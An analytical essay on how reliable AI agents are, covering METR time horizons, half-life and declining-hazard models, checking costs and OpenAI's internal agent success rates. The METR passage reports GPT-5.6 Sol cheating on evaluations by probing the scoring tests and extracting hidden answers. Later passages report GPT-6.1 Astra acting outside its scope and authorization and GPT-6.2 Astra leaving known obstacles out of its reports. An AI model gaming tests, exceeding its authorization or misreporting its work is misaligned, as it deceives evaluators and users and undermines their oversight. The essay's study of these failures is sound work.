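Succeeding half the time is a low standard for most jobs, and even a bookkeeper who succeeded 80% of the time would be dismissed. METR does not publish a 99% horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The alternative is to infer the 99% horizon from the shape of the curve.

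Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested a very simple shape. Suppose a task is a series of steps, any of which can ruin the attempt, and a model has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Its success rate then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon $h$ is its half-life:

$$p(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

A task twice as long as the half-life has a 25% success rate, and one four times as long has about 6%. To find the horizon for a higher success rate $q$, solve for $t$:

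$$t_q = h \log_2(1/q)$$

The logarithm is 0.32 for 80% and about 0.015 for 99%. A model with a 16-hour half-life would then have an 80% horizon of 5 hours 9 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes.

All three models in the table fall short of the 0.32 ratio that a constant failure rate implies, with ratios of 0.18, 0.09 and at most 0.19. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was 27 minutes, rather than the predicted 93. The models fail more often on short tasks than we would expect from their half-lives.

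Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who added one parameter to the formula:

$$p(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

When $k = 1$, the failure rate is constant. When $k$ is below 1, the chance of failing declines as the task goes on. Hamilton found $k$ below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The models' $k$ had hardly changed over the years, so they had improved by failing less often at every stage of a task.

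Part of the explanation may be that the tasks mix different kinds of work. Suppose a model is good at some kinds and bad at others, with a constant failure rate for each. It already fails at nearly all the long tasks of the kinds it is bad at, so lengthening the tasks further mainly reduces its success at the kinds it is good at. Its average success rate then falls more slowly than a single half-life would predict.

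For a model with a 50% horizon of exactly 16 hours, the choice of curve has large consequences:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 5 h 9 min | 14 min |
| Declining failure rate, $k = 0.6$ | 2 h 25 min | 50 seconds |
| METR's curve, drawn through Mythos Preview's 80% horizon | 3 h 6 min | 4 min |

Hamilton found that METR's curve fitted the data slightly better than the declining rate did, though Ord leans towards the declining rate as more plausible in advance. The present data are not enough to distinguish the two, and Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". A model with a 50% chance of completing two days' work may therefore be 99% reliable for 15 minutes of work or for less than a minute, and much paid work requires 99% reliability.

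### A horizon that depends on how METR counts cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three results. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic harness. In one task, it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer.

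| How METR treats the cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The first depends on detecting every cheat and assuming the model could not have done the task honestly. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. The last value counts cheating as success and is far beyond the range the tasks can measure. METR relied on other test scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models.

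METR has since supplemented its time horizons with other evidence. In September, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 using five difficult tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

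### Reliability on real research tasks

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. A program can score every task, none involves other people or agents, and mistakes have severe consequences in very few of them. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, draws on these limitations, which METR itself lists, to argue that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers. The rarity of severe consequences matters most for reliability, because a programmer who breaks a test environment can start again but may not be able to recover a customer's deleted records.

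OpenAI has published figures from its own research work, which is less tidy. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) finished assignments without help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates roughly doubled or more in seven months, so the models still had a lot left to gain. But some of the rise may have come from a change in which tasks researchers delegate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned of this possibility. If researchers learned to stop delegating tasks that agents do badly, the success rate would rise even with the same model.

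Agents' success rate also varies widely with the kind of work. They succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, 35% of assignments to launch one and 25% of assignments to write code for the systems that run finished models. An average over all research tasks would not show that an agent can be useful for monitoring training runs but poor at engineering.

The figures fit Ord's revised view better than his first one. If the failure rate were constant, doubling the length of a task would square its success rate, so 46% would fall to about 21%. The actual success rate for the longer group was 35%. Such a slow decline also implies poor reliability on short tasks. If the two groups are treated as tasks of three and six hours, a curve with a declining failure rate that passes through the October figures gives 80% success only at about ten minutes.

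Naam reaches similar numbers by a different method in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous assignments and faulty tools. Extending METR's trend using Epoch's Capabilities Index gives estimates that are 41 times his Google figure and 33 times his OpenAI figure.

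Part of that gap comes from the way METR times people. Its professionals work like new contractors who don't know the project, and an expert already familiar with the work might be up to ten times faster. Messier work and stricter judgement of the results would then account for the remaining factor of three or four. Naam is right that the test results don't transfer directly to research inside an AI company. His stronger conclusion, that the gap keeps growing, depends on extrapolated horizons for the newest models, because METR's last published measurements stop at the longest horizons its tasks can support.

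### Consistency and staying within instructions

Two models with the same success rate can differ greatly in usefulness. One might always solve the same half of its tasks and fail the rest, while another has a 50% chance of solving each task. A user can learn which tasks to give the first model, but has to check the second model's work every time.

METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and sometimes succeeded at the rest. So its 50% horizon did not mean that it had an even chance of success on each task. Trying again would have made no difference on about two-thirds of them.

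A model can also complete a task consistently and still be unreliable by doing something its user did not allow. An accountant who balances the books every month but moves money between accounts without permission is unreliable in the same way. Success rates miss such actions unless the testers look for them, as METR did with Sol.

This kind of unreliability led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026, when it had planned to launch the model in October. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model was not as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. OpenAI didn't say the model lacked ability. A more capable model may do more damage when it exceeds its instructions, because it can find more ways to do so.

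OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes its safety report, which describes the model as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but "more likely to omit known obstacles" when it reported on its work. Someone who reads "done" in the model's report has to find out what it left out, which takes time and money.

### What an accepted result costs

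The price of running a model is only part of the cost of using it. Let $r$ be the cost of one run, $c$ the cost of checking the result and $p$ the success rate. If a user repeats the task until a result passes the check, the average number of attempts is $1/p$, so

$$\text{expected cost per accepted result} = \frac{r + c}{p}$$

Suppose a run costs $5, checking the result costs $20, and the model succeeds 80% of the time. A good result takes 1.25 attempts on average, at $25 each, so it costs $31.25. A person paid $50 an hour earns that in about 38 minutes, so using the model saves money on any task that would take the person longer.

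In this example, most of the money goes to the person who does the checking:

| Change | Cost per accepted result |
|---|---|
| None | $31.25 |
| The model becomes free to run | $25.00 |
| The success rate rises to 99% | $25.25 |
| Checking costs half as much | $18.75 |

A free model would save less than one whose work took half as long to check. The cost of checking also affects whether a user should pay for more computing power. In a hypothetical task with the same trade-off as o1's mathematics contest, a hundredfold increase in computing power per answer would raise the success rate from 20% to 80%. A run would cost five cents at the lower setting and $5 at the higher one. If a person must check each answer for $20, the higher setting cuts the cost per good answer from about $100 to $31.25. If a program checks answers for free, a good answer costs 25 cents at the lower setting and $6.25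 at the higher one. The most economical setting therefore varies from task to task with the cost of checking.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that a failure doesn't change the next attempt's chance of success. GPT-5's results on METR's tasks show how wrong this assumption can be. Suppose the model always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third and has an even chance on the rest. A single attempt then succeeds half the time. If attempts were independent, ten of them would almost always include a success, but with this split, ten attempts per task would solve just under 67% of tasks. Further attempts at the tasks it can never solve would only add to the user's costs.

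A sensible user would give up and ask a person. If the person charges $H$ for the task, one attempt by the model followed by the person when necessary costs, on average,

$$r + c + (1 - p)H$$

This is less than $H$ whenever $r + c$ is less than $pH$. For a two-hour task at $50 an hour, $H$ is $100. With the earlier figures, trying the model first costs $45 on average, and it saves money as long as the model succeeds more than a quarter of the time. It never saves money on a job that a person could do in 20 minutes, because the check alone costs more than the person's work.

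This helps to explain why people value agents that fail more often than they succeed. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. Infobae reports another internal poll in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer using a 2024 model. These are the opinions of people who build the agents for a living, but they are consistent with the arithmetic.

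The other assumption is that checking never lets a bad result through. Suppose the checker misses one bad result in ten. Out of 100 attempts, the user then accepts 80 good results and two bad ones. The apparent cost falls to $30.49, because accepting mistakes saves money at first, but if each mistake later costs $1,000 to fix, the real cost is about $55. Such mistakes do occur. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that work OpenAI's agents had apparently completed could still need substantial correction by a person.

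### Falling prices and rising bills

Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that the price of reaching a given test score was falling by a factor of about five to ten each year. They also noted that many record scores had come from more expensive models. Developers can therefore spend more to reach new levels of performance even as last year's level gets cheaper.

Cheaper runs lower some bills more than others. In the earlier example, a tenfold fall in the run cost, from $5 to 50 cents, lowers the cost of an accepted result by only 18%, to $25.63. Where checking is automatic, the user gets the whole saving.

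At the prices OpenAI charges its customers, its median researcher used $1,500 worth of agents a day in September 2026 and $2,400 a day in October. At the 90th percentile, the figure rose from $11,000 to $23,000. Infobae reports 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, 11 times as many as in May. If that figure and the October median describe the same typical researcher, an agent workday cost about $420 at list prices, which is much closer to a professional's daily pay than the price of a single answer would suggest.

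A rising bill could mean that the agents are getting more done or that they are spending longer on the same work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out that OpenAI's earlier figures did not show that more running time produced proportionally more research. Experiments per researcher had reached a record, but researchers also had more computing power to run them.

Results at the limit of what models can do can be very expensive. In Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős runs, which used problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems within a fixed budget. Across all attempts, it reportedly solved five at a cost of over $220,000, or at least $44,000 per solved problem. Whether that is cheap depends on what a solution is worth and how long a mathematician would have needed. But the number of problems the model could solve depended on the budget,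 so a claim that it does a task cheaply has to include the cost of failed attempts.

According to OpenAI, its newer models are still lowering these costs. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens, and the company told Bloomberg that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. If independent tests confirm this, there was still room to improve on GPT-6 Astra's cost, even for tasks it could already do.

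### Fast answers and finished work

METR reports that when agents complete a task successfully, they are typically several times faster than people. They write code more quickly, and they often get it right on the first attempt, where a programmer would revise it several times and look things up. METR doesn't publish exact times because they vary too much with the harness and the company hosting the model. The comparison also excludes failed attempts and the time someone then spends checking the work.

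The cost formula works for time as well. Suppose a task takes a person two hours, and an agent finishes an attempt in 30 minutes, with 24 minutes for checking and an 80% success rate. The expected time to an accepted result is

$$\frac{30 + 24}{0.8} = 67.5 \text{ minutes}$$

An agent that works four times as fast as a person therefore delivers good work less than twice as fast. If it answered instantly, the average time would still be 30 minutes, all of it spent checking.

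Users can reduce the delay by running two copies of the agent at once and checking the second result only if the first is bad. If the attempts are independent, the expected time falls to about 61 minutes, but the cost rises from $31.25 to about $35.42. Each additional copy helps less, since at least one of the first two succeeds 96% of the time.

Long tasks can also be delayed because agents often need help partway through. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours required at least one human intervention. If an agent gets stuck at midnight and nobody looks until nine, the task waits nine hours for what may be a few minutes of help, however fast the model is.

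Even so, AI agents do save time. OpenAI's researchers can now build and test an experimental tool in a day, when it used to take several, according to TechRadar. That figure is more useful to an employer than the number of tokens a model produces per second, because it includes the time people spend on the work. But it covers only one kind of work, at a company whose staff know the agents unusually well. A hospital or a tax office would have to measure its own savings.
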